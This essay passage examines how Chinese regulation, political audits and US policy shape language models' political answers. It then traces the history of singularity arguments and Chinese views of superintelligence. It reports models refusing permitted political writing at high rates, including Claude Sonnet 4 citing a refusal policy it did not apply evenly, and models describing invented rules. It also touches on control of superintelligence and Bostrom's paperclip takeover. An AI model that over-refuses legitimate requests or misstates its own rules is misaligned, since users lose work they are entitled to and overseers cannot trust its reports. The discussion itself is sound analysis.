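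Control begins with the training text. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy". Developers may use foreign text, which here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. The trained model then has to pass three tests:

| What the test checks | Smallest permitted question bank | Pass mark |
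|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of sampled answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions on the political and discrimination risks | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 questions, including some on China's political system, history and customs | Refuses no more than 5% |

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, introduced the limit on refusals to keep chatbots from avoiding political subjects altogether, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*. A model has to answer ordinary questions about the Chinese system without harming the national image, and repeating the official position is probably the simplest way to do both.

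Developers run these tests themselves. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an analysis of the 2024 draft by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, points out that the standard is a recommendation, not a binding law. The tests use plain questions and answers, and developers don't have to try to trick the model. But provincial regulators often demanded higher scores than the draft did. NetEase, which helps other companies comply, advised developers to show that their models refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions.

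Regulators then test the model themselves. In 2024, Chinese lawyers described the process to Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The company gives test accounts to the provincial authorities, who question the model before its launch. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported the same year that officials were putting long lists of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. There is no official account of what the regulators ask.

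This doesn't guarantee that models comply. When researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked chatbots difficult questions about core socialist values, the best chatbot, from ByteDance, gave compliant answers only 66.4% of the time, Asia Business Daily reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also doubts in its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) how closely companies will follow the standards while they rush to release new models.

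Some of the controls are separate from the model. A service in China also screens what users type, using tools such as a list of at least 10,000 keywords, and employs human monitors. A company in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own computers without those controls, but the model still retains whatever it learned from filtered text and from training to pass the tests.

### Chinese models on Chinese politics

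For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. He did the study for Vals AI, a company that tests models. Some questions were factual, while others asked for an opinion or a judgement about what ought to happen. The models answered in their own words in English, Russian, Spanish, and both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. The scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and a mixed answer counts as 0.

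The main chart shows 25 models, apparently in order from most to least pro-China. DeepSeek R1 is at the top and xAI's Grok 4.7 is at the bottom. The first six are Chinese, but below them the order no longer follows nationality. Solar Pro 4, from South Korea, is seventh. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is fourteenth, behind three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Chinese models sometimes criticise the Chinese government directly. Asked "does china violate human rights?", GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered yes and added that the United Nations, human rights organisations, journalists and several governments had documented the violations extensively. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Communist Party's account of events.

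Most recent Chinese models rarely refused to answer and often endorsed official positions instead, as one would expect from rules that penalize refusals. DeepSeek's latest model was an exception and refused often, but so did an American model. *Model Audit*, which tested models on political prompts in Chinese and English, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of them in one or both languages, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

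A model's place on the chart depends partly on how readers count refusals. When a model avoids a question about Tiananmen Square, for example, Vals AI lets readers treat the refusal as neutral, count it as fully pro-China or leave it out.

#### Language and setting

Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models. One likely cause is the state-controlled media in the training text. A model may also fit its answer to what a user writing in that language would expect.

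Ozerov tested this second explanation by telling models that a company in a particular country was using them internally. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States. The questions stayed the same, so training text in a particular language can't be the whole explanation. These models seem able to give more than one account of Chinese politics, depending on where they are told they are being used.

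Requiring a yes-or-no answer also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made models more likely to reason about which answer the tester expected. Chinese models typically leaned less pro-China when they ran inside software for coding agents. A model's score on a chat test may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent.

#### What counts as pro-China

The scale reflects a political standpoint. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority. A model could therefore score higher for saying something true and favourable to the government, such as that poverty has fallen enormously. It could also score higher for saying that public order matters more than the right to protest, an opinion many people hold without any loyalty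 to Beijing. A model close to −1 disagrees with the Chinese government very consistently, but it isn't necessarily more accurate or more neutral than a model close to 0.

An earlier audit has a similar difficulty. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five leading Chinese models failed to give accurate information in 60% of their answers to prompts about false claims that Beijing promotes. One of the claims was that there is no such thing as a Taiwanese president, which is false as a description of who governs the island. Another was that Taiwan is part of China, but this is a dispute about sovereignty, so an audit that marks the claim wrong is taking a side.

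#### Effects beyond China

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* avoids part of this problem because it looks at questions about countries other than China. When asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities, some Chinese models stopped discussing the country in the question and recited China's official positions. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi did this in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four. A rule about how models discuss China has apparently made them worse at discussing other countries.

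Political wording can also appear in ordinary work. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user who asked for something unrelated to politics could easily miss these terms.

### Which leaders will a model criticise?

In 2024, Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University asked models to describe thousands of political figures in English and Chinese, then assessed how favourable each description was. This method doesn't start from one government's positions. The same model described people more or less favourably depending on the language. Western and non-Western models also differed on prominent people in international conflicts, and Western models differed from one another, for example on figures linked to inclusion and social inequality.

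The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested what models will write. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It then asked ten models for things like a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about each of four targets in every place: a leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole.

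Models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about places with restrictive laws, and 14% of those about places with permissive laws. All the questions were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. The board compared places by their legal systems, and three of the five permissive ones are Chile, Japan and Taiwan, so it would be wrong to conclude that chatbots are more willing to criticise Western leaders.

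The developer's nationality explains little of the result. The table shows how often eight of the models refused to write critical material:

| Model | Developer's country | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
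| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |

The two DeepSeek models are in the middle of the American range, and Google makes both a model that refused nothing and one that treated the two groups very differently. Some of these figures are uncertain, because a separate table in the study reports that Gemini 3 Flash refused 25% of requests about Taiwan, which contradicts the zero above. The figures would agree if that table had mixed up the labels of the Google and DeepSeek models and swapped those of the two OpenAI models. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 already match.

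In some refusals, models cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, saying it could not violate "lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch. In other refusals, models cited a general policy that they didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

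The idea that models have absorbed restrictive laws doesn't explain their refusals about Taiwan, which has free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Developers may have trained their models to be careful with any subject that looks like an international dispute, which would affect requests about both Taiwan and China. The Oversight Board examined only the models' answers and does not claim to know the cause.

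The board also asked the models for opinions and told them to answer yes or no. The models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, often appealing to democratic values. But they were also more likely to advise against joining a protest in the restrictive places, usually because of the danger to the user. The same model could therefore advise someone in Bangkok against both supporting the government and joining a protest.

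A model's account of its own instructions is a popular kind of evidence, but it needs support from the model's behaviour, because a model can describe rules that don't exist, as Claude did when it invented policies. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes how researchers at the China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to set out guidelines for answering questions about China's reputation, which included being positive. These guidelines are plausible, given what Chinese regulators want, but Qwen3 could have invented them too.

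### State influence in the United States

The American government has also tried to shape the values of models, but through its own purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts.

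A year after the order, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed going beyond government purchases. It asked for public comment on a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers the commission's premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board recorded.

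A Chinese company can't launch a public chatbot until regulators are satisfied with it, whereas an American company that ignores the order loses federal customers but can keep selling to everyone else. However, federal contracts are valuable and building a separate model for the government costs money, so a company may prefer to change the version all its customers use.

The American order also covers everyday morality. It mainly targets ideas about race and sex, while the strictest Chinese tests concern the state. China's standard does, however, list discrimination by sex, ethnicity and belief among its 31 risks. Both governments describe their demands as removing something harmful from the model, which can hide that somebody has to decide what a neutral or healthy answer would be.

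### Models built for one country or region

Some governments and companies have responded by building their own models. Kan and colleagues recommend something similar, arguing that a single set of cultural standards can make differences between societies look like moral defects. A national model may handle local languages and customs better, but it does not necessarily reflect the values of the people who use it.

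Russia has two well-known national models, GigaChat from the bank Sber and YandexGPT from the internet company Yandex. *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* ("Russian scientists have studied the cultural code of AI"), by the journalist Герцен, reports research that found models absorb the values of the people who train them, especially in post-training. GigaChat and YandexGPT are post-trained in Russia and reproduce the Russian context more accurately, though this could mean little more than knowing Russian books and holidays. The same research found that the language of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, so a Russian who writes to a foreign model in Russian may get some of that accuracy too.

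AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the first version from scratch but built later ones on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Building on existing models is sensible for a small country because pretraining is the most expensive stage, but it also means that the regional model starts with whatever an American or Chinese company has trained into it.

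Further training only partly removes such a starting point. Ozerov examined several versions of Qwen that other developers had retrained to make them less favourable to Beijing. Some endorsed official positions less often than the original did, but the original's lean could still show. The Oversight Board expects restrictions in an underlying model to be harder to override than rules a customer adds later. Neither tested SEA-LION, but its developers have reason to check what their Qwen-based version writes about the South China Sea, where several countries it serves have disputes with China.

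Chinese regulators have also had to consider whether companies may build services on foreign models. An early technical document required Chinese companies building on someone else's model to use one registered with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, while some lawyers thought that enough further training would make a foreign model acceptable. According to Bit Wise, the 2024 draft standard dropped the clause, so companies could start from a foreign model as long as the finished service passed the tests.

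## Is the singularity an American idea?

Americans gave the singularity its name and most of its publicity, but much of the reasoning behind it came from Europeans. Several critics still think the idea belongs to one culture. They trace it to Christian visions of the end of the world, to science fiction, to white elites' picture of intelligence, or to eugenics. Each of these claims might be evidence that the idea is false or that its supporters emphasise some things and neglect others, or it might only explain where the idea came from.

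### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might become more intelligent than people. He said that even if people could keep it subordinate by switching off the power at strategic moments, they should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, counts this among the early statements of the idea of superintelligence.

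I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, explained how such a machine might come about. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the potential of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to advance explosively after that.

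Good spoke on the subject in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an American engineering meeting in January 1963, then turned the talks into his best-known paper (flyingpenguin, *Good 1964*). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote Good. He also believed that human survival depended on building one early.

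Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, first wrote about what he called the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He described four routes: people might build an intelligent computer, computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain. In the 1950s, John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician in the United States, had already spoken of an approaching singularity in history, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technological progress.

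The American inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that progress speeds up under a general law of history, and that people would merge with their machines. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, focused on the dangers in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources, including people, because its goal sets no limit on how many to make.

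Some writers had such ideas but did not influence this tradition. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem foresaw machine intelligence in his *Summa*, but English readers had no complete translation until 2014, according to nworbmot's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*. American fiction had a version before any of these authors, in John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", which Chalmers (2010) points to in *The Singularity*.

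Chalmers also collected several forecasts, including one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. The table adds Good's earlier guess and Chalmers's own estimate.

| Author | Country | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1962) | Britain | A guess of 1978 |
| Good (1965) | Britain | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 |
| Vinge (1993) | United States | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
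| Yudkowsky (1996) | United States | A singularity by 2021 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | United States | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| Chalmers (2010) | Australia | Human-level AI probably before 2100, but not before 2040 |

Good's estimate was far too early, and Yudkowsky later withdrew his. These failures count against their timing, but much less against the underlying argument, which doesn't depend on a precise date.

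### The argument in premises

Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, divided Good's reasoning into separate premises, so that an opponent has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

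1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Here "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Every step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

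Chalmers argues that there will be AI because the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. He also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces AI is extendible, meaning easy to improve. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to get geniuses. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy cleverer either. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning program and extend the training.

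The step from AI+ to AI++ needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, capability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

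Chalmers takes such diminishing returns seriously but doubts that they would prevent an intelligence explosion. He argues that even among people, fairly small differences in ability separate someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing important. If an explosion doesn't happen, he thinks the more likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, choose not to build the next generation.

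All of this assumes that intelligence is one thing that people can measure and compare in any system. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper defines them by comparison with humans, but leaves open what to compare. Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a concept of intelligence. It requires that some ability, perhaps programming, lets a system build others with more of the same ability, and that other important abilities grow along with it. Better programming may lead to better science but not better peacemaking, so each ability needs its own evidence.

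### Visions of the end of the world

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares popular books about AI with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He finds three elements in the early religious movements behind this writing: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men see the body as a problem because it limits learning and eventually dies. They expect a new world of intelligent machines, which people will enter by copying their minds into computers, and they even expect these minds to recreate the dead.

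*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes how far such ideas had spread. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a nanotechnology bill. Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. But experts often disagreed with these ideas or ignored them. Most contributors to a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought the singularity was a long way off or impossible. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed his claims.

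The parallel with apocalyptic writing is close for Moravec and Kurzweil, but Chalmers's premises contain nothing about life after death. His conclusion also fails if people decide not to build the machines, whereas in apocalyptic writing God has already fixed the outcome. Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence. Good hoped for an effective "deus ex machina", but he also adapted a Marxist slogan, "Oracles of the world unite!", although his essay isn't Marxist.

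Geraci also claims that apocalyptic religion caused these Western beliefs. A resemblance can't establish that, but comparing societies is a better test. He contrasts the West with Japan, where he thinks Buddhist and Shinto traditions have helped people welcome robots into public life. However, *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek is also devoted to building AGI. So a Christian culture isn't necessary for the goal, though Chinese researchers may have adopted the goal from American ones. Geraci wants people to notice the predictions' religious background because the predictions influence funding and policy whether or not they come true. He doesn't argue that this background makes them false.

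In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) goes further and concludes from the similarities that policymakers should give the warnings less weight. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI fit these stages fairly well. But one of Thelot's examples is a story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit the pattern too, and governments would still need to act on it.

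The record of past prophecies is a better argument. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious, and Geraci points out in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have a poor record. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, including most of those in the table, but a poor reason to reject premises that people can check for themselves. A list of past predictions also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

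### Science fiction and Silicon Valley

Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter *China Talk*, told Thompson that science fiction has deeply influenced the people building AI in the West. He said they believe they are building the future they read about as children, though he called this "sort of a hot take". His examples were utopian novels such as *The Player of Games* by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks.

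Vinge's paper is more direct evidence. Nine of its 30 numbered sources are works of fiction, including *Dune* and two of his own stories. He suggests that science fiction writers first felt the effects of the approaching singularity when they found they could no longer imagine even the fairly near future. Hipple's *Encounters with Emergent Deities* describes how AI research has also influenced fiction.

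Novels may have made some parts of the singularity easier to believe in. A story needs a turning point, and a machine that becomes conscious overnight provides a better one than twenty years of uneven office automation. Readers may therefore expect a sudden break without having much evidence for it, and think too little about duller matters, such as who will own the machines. This selective emphasis would not affect whether AI systems can design successively better ones.

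### Race, intelligence and eugenics

*The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) argues that people in the English-speaking West mostly portray intelligent machines as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. Its examples include humanoid robots, the standard middle-class English of chatbots, and the pictures Google returns for "artificial intelligence". It also cites experiments in which Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of white and black people. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned the robot the matching race, although they could have answered that race did not apply.

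Cave and Dihal offer three interpretations. Designers may reproduce the mostly white surroundings they work in. People in a culture that has long credited white people with intelligence and power may picture a powerful mind as white. Finally, white robot servants let people imagine a life of ease from which people of colour have disappeared. The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for its causes, but the pattern is not uniform. One of their sources describes the vast majority of humanlike robots as "Asian or Caucasian". In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) asks researchers to study how race combines with gender and other characteristics in these portrayals.

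This suggests that familiar visions of AI leave out many people's hopes and fears, though it doesn't affect whether machines will surpass people. Cave (2020) makes a related point about class in *The Problem with Intelligence*. He argues that people associate intelligence with professionals, and that this can misdirect their worries about AI.

Cave's history of intelligence bears more directly on the argument's premises. Aristotle wrote that people who lack reason are slaves by nature. Europeans later used similar rankings of mental ability to justify colonial rule, and American psychologists used intelligence tests to support racial segregation and limits on immigration. Cave suggests that this link between intelligence and domination encourages fear of superintelligence, because people who accept the link expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them.

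He adds that this history doesn't discredit the whole science of measuring intelligence. Nor does it remove the danger Bostrom describes, since a machine that is good at planning and acquiring resources needs no right to rule. But it is a reason to examine the assumption that being more intelligent means being more powerful, especially as the most intelligent people seldom run governments.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity through selective breeding. *TESCREAL*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, lists the seven movements they group under that acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which has Russian roots), rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres want to explain how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people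 to build it, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Good's 1962 essay gives their thesis some support, because he saw breeding people and building machines as two ways to reach the same end. He wrote that if machines turned out to have limited intelligence, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women".

That is still weak evidence about what AI developers believe today. Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether a label for such a loosely connected group of beliefs tells us anything. Even Globaia, in a sympathetic summary, notes that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views, and that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection. An idea's bad origins don't make it false either. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation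 for that reason.

Gebru and Torres's argument matters more for the decision to build AGI than for predictions about it. Machines' capabilities don't depend on what anyone wants, but people often build them because of somebody's idea of a better world. Everyone else can reasonably ask whose idea it is and whether they share it.

### Does it matter where an argument comes from?

Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. Whether Chalmers's argument succeeds depends on its premises, not on who first thought of them. Eden makes a similar complaint about critics who dismiss the singularity as a "rapture of the nerds" without answering the careful versions. The same principle applies to sceptics. Chalmers suspects that academics resisted the idea partly because it seemed so speculative, but that would not make their objections wrong.

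Those who stress culture can reasonably reply that people tend to overlook premises that everyone around them accepts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AGI is the "anchor" for how Americans see AI. They respond to every safety incident and every big mathematical result by asking whether AGI is close. He thinks China's leaders judge the same news without that conclusion in mind. An American who always asks whether AGI is close may take news as confirmation that it is, when the news is equally compatible with slower progress.

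The origins of a belief also affect how strongly agreement supports it. If a thousand engineers conclude that superintelligence is near, their agreement is evidence if they reached that view independently, but it may count for little more than one engineer's opinion if they all read the same few novels and moved to the same city. They may still be right, but in that case the view's popularity in San Francisco is a poor reason to think so.

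Material circumstances may also influence people's expectations. The researcher Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, argues that each country's vision of AI follows what it already controls. The United States has plenty of chips, and people there expect software to improve itself, while China is strong in manufacturing, and people there expect progress to come through robots.

### What recent events can test

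There is now much more evidence for AI and for the step to AI+ than in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Developers have also produced a long series of better models by improving and scaling up the same general method, as one would expect if the method is extendible. It is harder to say whether today's systems already count as AI+, because they far surpass most people in some subjects but still make basic mistakes in others.

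AI systems also write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. This is relevant to the step to AI++ because it shows that machines can help design their successors, but it doesn't establish the proportionality thesis. Suppose AI systems double the amount of research a company does each year. If the company's models improve by more each year than the year before, progress is accelerating. If they improve by the same amount every year, each experiment contributes half as much as it did a year earlier, and the work must keep doubling just to keep progress steady. To tell which case holds, researchers need to compare the rate of improvement with the amount of work behind it, because AI could do the same share of the research in either.

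Other disagreements come from how people view intelligence. Those who see it as a single general ability will expect a machine that gets good enough at mathematics and programming to become good at everything else, while those who see it as many separate skills will want evidence for each one. Progress in mathematics is weak evidence of skill in negotiation, for example, where nobody can check the answer with a computer.

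Kurzweil's law of accelerating progress depends on a view of history, because someone who chose different inventions and events as milestones could draw a different curve. Chalmers doesn't rely on this law, but his argument requires that people keep building more capable machines. Vinge thought competition would ensure this, since a country that banned the technology would let someone else get it first. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. In 2026, Thompson often hears similar reasoning, that America must slow down, but that it can't unless China does, and that China won't.

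Believing that a race to build superintelligence is unavoidable can help to cause one. If every government expects its rivals to build superintelligence, each has a reason to build it first. I. J. Good imagined a different outcome in 1962, during the Cold War. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he wrote, the machines could meet at a summit conference and would presumably decide to join together. He wanted the United Nations to control the result.

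## How is superintelligence understood in China?

Several Chinese companies have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's main theory journal published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. For years, most foreign observers thought that China's government and companies wanted useful AI and had little interest in machines that surpass people. That view is harder to defend now than it was in 2024, but Chinese philosophers, executives, researchers and officials differ widely about superintelligence.

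### What the words mean

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "for general use", and they also appear in the term for a general-purpose large model, the kind behind a chatbot. An official who writes 通用人工智能 may therefore mean a machine with the full range of human abilities, or just software that can do many tasks.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks the official meaning of 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") has changed. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Qian writes that when Beijing used the term in 2017, readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. But the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 tells researchers to explore pathways to 通用人工智能 and lists general-purpose large models separately, so the older reading no longer fits.

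William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, think foreigners have made too much of the ambiguity. They told Kuo in *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as "AGI". Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that authors use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

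This is good evidence of what researchers mean, but officials can use a technical term more loosely in a government plan. Foreign readers who always translate the term as AGI may mistake a plan to improve office software for a race to superintelligence, while those who always translate it as general-purpose AI will miss the cases where the author does mean AGI.

The English abbreviation "AGI" is no more reliable. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* (2025) describes "Way to AGI", an online community that claims eight million members. Of the hundreds of documents in its wiki, only two discuss AGI as a concept, both by the same author. The rest mostly teach people to build simple chatbots and make money from them. These hobbyists use "AGI" as a fashionable word for the AI business.

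"Superintelligence" can also mean something different in Chinese discussions. In China Daily's English-language *Superintelligence development* (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi describes it as surpassing people in every respect and being "regarded as a life-like entity" with a consciousness of its own. Bostrom's paperclip machine needs only great ability and a badly chosen goal, not consciousness. Someone who thinks machines can never be conscious could therefore dismiss superintelligence in Zeng's sense and still have reason to worry about Bostrom's.

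### Philosophers

Bing Song, who has led the Berggruen Institute's work in China, asked Chinese philosophers to write about AI for the collection *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021). Song found them less alarmed by the prospect of superhuman machines than many Western thinkers, and attributes this partly to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, none of which treats humans as masters of the rest of the world. In Confucian and Daoist thought, people form a trinity with heaven and earth and have to fit into a larger order. Daoist stories also often feature immortals with superhuman powers, which may make superhuman machines seem less shocking. Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among many, and the fixed self as an illusion.

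These ideas may well make a philosopher calmer about AI, but it is much harder to show that they influence an engineer in Shenzhen, who may never have read the classical texts. Old traditions can also support many different conclusions, and Song's explanation would be more convincing if philosophers who knew these traditions agreed about AI.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is best known for reviving *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an ancient idea of a political order that includes the whole world. In a 2018 essay on the near and distant worries raised by AI, he treated a machine able to reflect on itself and change its own rules as a threat to humanity's existence. He thought that giving such a machine human desires and values would make it more dangerous, because those are what people fight over. As a safeguard, he imagined a built-in self-destruct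 program that would activate at any attempt to remove it.

Zeng takes nearly the opposite view. In the *China Daily* excerpts, he thinks training on human feedback will probably fail with a superintelligence, and he hopes the machine will develop empathy and altruism by itself. Both men think superintelligence could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether moral feeling would make it safer. Western researchers disagree about this too, and neither position follows from being Chinese.

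In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, argues that each culture's technology is tied to that culture's view of the cosmos and of morality, a relationship he calls "cosmotechnics". If he is right, technology need not progress along a single line from stone tools to the singularity, with some countries ahead and others behind. People could ask what they want intelligent machines for before asking how soon someone will build the most powerful one.

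Hui claims that technology can take other paths, though today's models are little evidence that China has taken one. Chinese and American companies train the same kinds of models, often on the same kinds of chips. An engineer at a large Chinese technology company, interviewed anonymously in *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), calls "Chinese AI" merely "a geopolitical label". The similarity of today's models can't refute Hui's claim about what is possible, and he already knows that China has adopted modern technology from the West, which he regards as a loss.

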